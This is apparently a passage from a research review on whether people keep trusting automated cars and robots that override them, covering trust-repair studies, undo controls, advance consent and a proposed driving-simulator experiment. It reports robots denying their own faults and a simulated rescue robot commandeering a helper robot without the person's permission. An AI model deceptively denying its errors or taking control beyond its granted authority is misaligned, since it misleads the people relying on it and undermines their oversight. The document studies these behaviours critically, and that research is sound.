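When an automated car does something undesirable, people want to know more than the reason. In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025), 23.9% of participants' questions about an automated car's behaviour concerned repairing trust. They asked whether anyone was hurt, whether the car could have avoided the crash, and how it would get out of the snow. After an override, a short replay of the sensor data would answer some of these questions and help the driver judge whether the car had been right. The car should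 show it only once she has stopped or the traffic is calm.

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that enabling a machine to disobey people is pointless unless it can also give considered reasons that justify doing so. This is a sensible standard for a household robot, but an emergency braking system has to give its reasons afterwards, and an engineer has to make sure they describe what actually triggered the brakes.

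### Apologies, promises and denials

Researchers have studied trust repair mostly after ordinary errors. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, had people send robots to deliver medicine in a simulated hospital or steer them by hand. The robots succeeded 75% of the time by themselves. After a failure, a robot gave a short explanation, a longer one that usually described how staff were fixing the fault, an apology with a promise, or a denial that it had made a mistake. From the choices of 16 participants, the researchers estimated how likely trust was to stay high or recover:

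| After a failure | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
| Denial | 88% | 0% |

Sixteen people are too few to conclude much from the smaller differences. But a successful delivery had a 21% chance of turning low trust into high trust, about twice that of the best message, apparently because people wanted to see the robot work.

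The scoring shows why restoring trust can be the wrong goal. Participants earned 50 points when the robot delivered successfully, lost 100 when it failed, and earned 30 for delivering by hand. The robot succeeded 75% of the time, so sending it earned an average of 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points. On points alone, participants should have made every delivery by hand, but when their trust was high, they sent the robot at least 91% of the time. If a denial had kept their trust high, they would have earned about 17.5 fewer points, on average, for each further delivery they left to the robot. Mangalindan and colleagues rightly advise against denials that deceive people.

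Other experiments had different results for denials. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) summarises research in which robots that blamed themselves and apologised regained more trust than robots that denied the fault. In some conditions, a denial was worse than making no attempt to repair trust. Apologies, explanations and promises also became less effective as violations accumulated, and breaking a promise reduced trust more than failing again after a simpler attempt at repair. A car that wrongly overrides its driver because of a poor sensor will make the same mistake again, so it shouldn't promise to improve unless someone has fixed the fault.

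An apology makes even less sense after a correct override, because it would imply that the car did something wrong. De Visser and colleagues recommend repairing trust that is too low and dampening expectations that are too high. If a driver expects to be rescued every time after the car saves her, the car might show her how close it came to failing. New work on trust repair still concentrates on ordinary mistakes. For example, *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust* (2026) describes a plan to compare a humorous apology with a generic one after an error in a box-sorting task.

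### Being able to take back control

People may trust a machine more when they can overrule it, even if they never do. Oetermann, Dautzenberg and colleagues (2022), in *EMMI*, attribute this finding to a 2016 study by Schaefer and Straub on driverless vehicles. Because taking over suddenly can be dangerous, Oetermann and colleagues propose letting passengers influence the car indirectly instead of controlling it directly.

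An unused button may raise trust without making the car any safer. That might help someone who distrusts a good system, but it could give false comfort to someone who trusts the system too much. The button also can't undo an override that has finished. For slower tasks, designers can let users undo what the system did. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026) compares systems that ask for confirmation, act but let the user undo the action, or act without either safeguard. Suppose a smart pill dispenser records a tablet as taken because someone opened the lid. If they only opened it to look, they can correct the record, and the mistake does little harm to their health or their trust.

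*Put Words into Action*, a master's thesis (Kroon, 2025), tested whether a machine that has taken authority from people can repair their trust by returning that authority. Thirty people each led a simulated search-and-rescue team with two robots. They controlled a helper robot, and the second robot normally asked before using it. About four minutes in, the second robot ordered the helper to assist it without asking the participant. It then promised to do better. For half of the participants, it also became less autonomous, and they received a button to forbid it from using the helper.

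Trust did not recover in either group. With the promise alone, the average trust score went from 66.3 before the violation to 60.2 after it and 58.8 at the end. With the promise and the returned authority, it went from 63.8 to 61.7 and then 55.1. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Nine of the 15 people who had the button used it to forbid cooperation, so they evidently wanted some control over the robots. Eight of those nine later allowed cooperation again at least once.

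Kroon suggests that the promise and the button may have reminded people of the violation. The simulation also slowed down badly towards the end, which participants complained about and which could have lowered trust in both groups. With 15 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation, so it can't rule out a useful benefit. The experiment is still closer to a real override than the other repair experiments, because the robot took a decision away from a person who had the authority to make it. But the robot wasn't preventing an accident, so the result may not apply to a machine that overrules someone for their own safety.

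### Agreeing to an override beforehand

People can consent in advance to an override they would resist at the time. For example, a driver who knows she gets drowsy might tell her car to pull over if she ignores two alerts. If it does, she has less reason to feel that it has taken control from her, because it is following her own instruction.

A formal agreement between people and machines could plausibly protect trust after an override, but there is very little evidence that it does. In de Visser and colleagues' model of human-machine trust, teammates who see a risk in working together can propose such an agreement or relax an existing one. The researchers don't test how the agreement affects trust after an override.

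Buying a car with emergency braking is weak consent, since a buyer may not know when it will act. Consent would be stronger if the driver had chosen which actions to allow, had experienced both a correct intervention and a false one, and could change her mind whenever the car was parked. Such consent might preserve her trust after a correct override that she didn't understand, but it shouldn't after a false one, because she agreed to let the car stop her when she was drowsy, not when sunglasses hid her eyes from the camera. A manufacturer could also misuse her agreement to blame her for the car's mistakes.

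### The missing experiment

To find out whether people keep trusting a system that overrides them, researchers would have to follow the same people through repeated overrides, some correct and some false, and compare them with people who received only warnings. The F-16 interviews covered a year but had no comparison group of this kind. Other studies have done parts of this experiment. Azevedo-Sa, Jayaraman and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the Effects of False Alarms and Misses on Humans' Trust*, had people do another task in a simulated car with a collision alarm and emergency braking. The system sometimes missed obstacles or gave false alarms. The Munich researchers staged correct and false braking in a real car.

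A study could bring drivers to a simulator once a week for two months. Most drives would be uneventful, because people who meet an emergency every few minutes learn to expect one. The car would override one group of drivers and only warn the other, and both groups would face the same hazards and sensor errors. After each event, some drivers in each group would see a replay showing what the sensors had detected and what was really there. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in trust of half a standard deviation, the study would need about 64 people in each group it compares.

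Researchers would ask drivers about their trust in the system before and after each event, and again a week later, because the benefit of an explanation may take time to appear. They would also record how often drivers checked their mirrors, how closely they followed other cars, whether they switched the system off, and how many collisions they had, including being hit from behind after the system braked unnecessarily.

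In the last session, the system would fail to respond to a hazard that an attentive driver could avoid. If overrides had led people to expect a rescue, more people in the override group would crash here than in the warning-only group. If people lose trust because they don't understand correct overrides, those who see the replays should lose less. If their trust is well calibrated, it should fall after false overrides, whether or not the car gave an apology.
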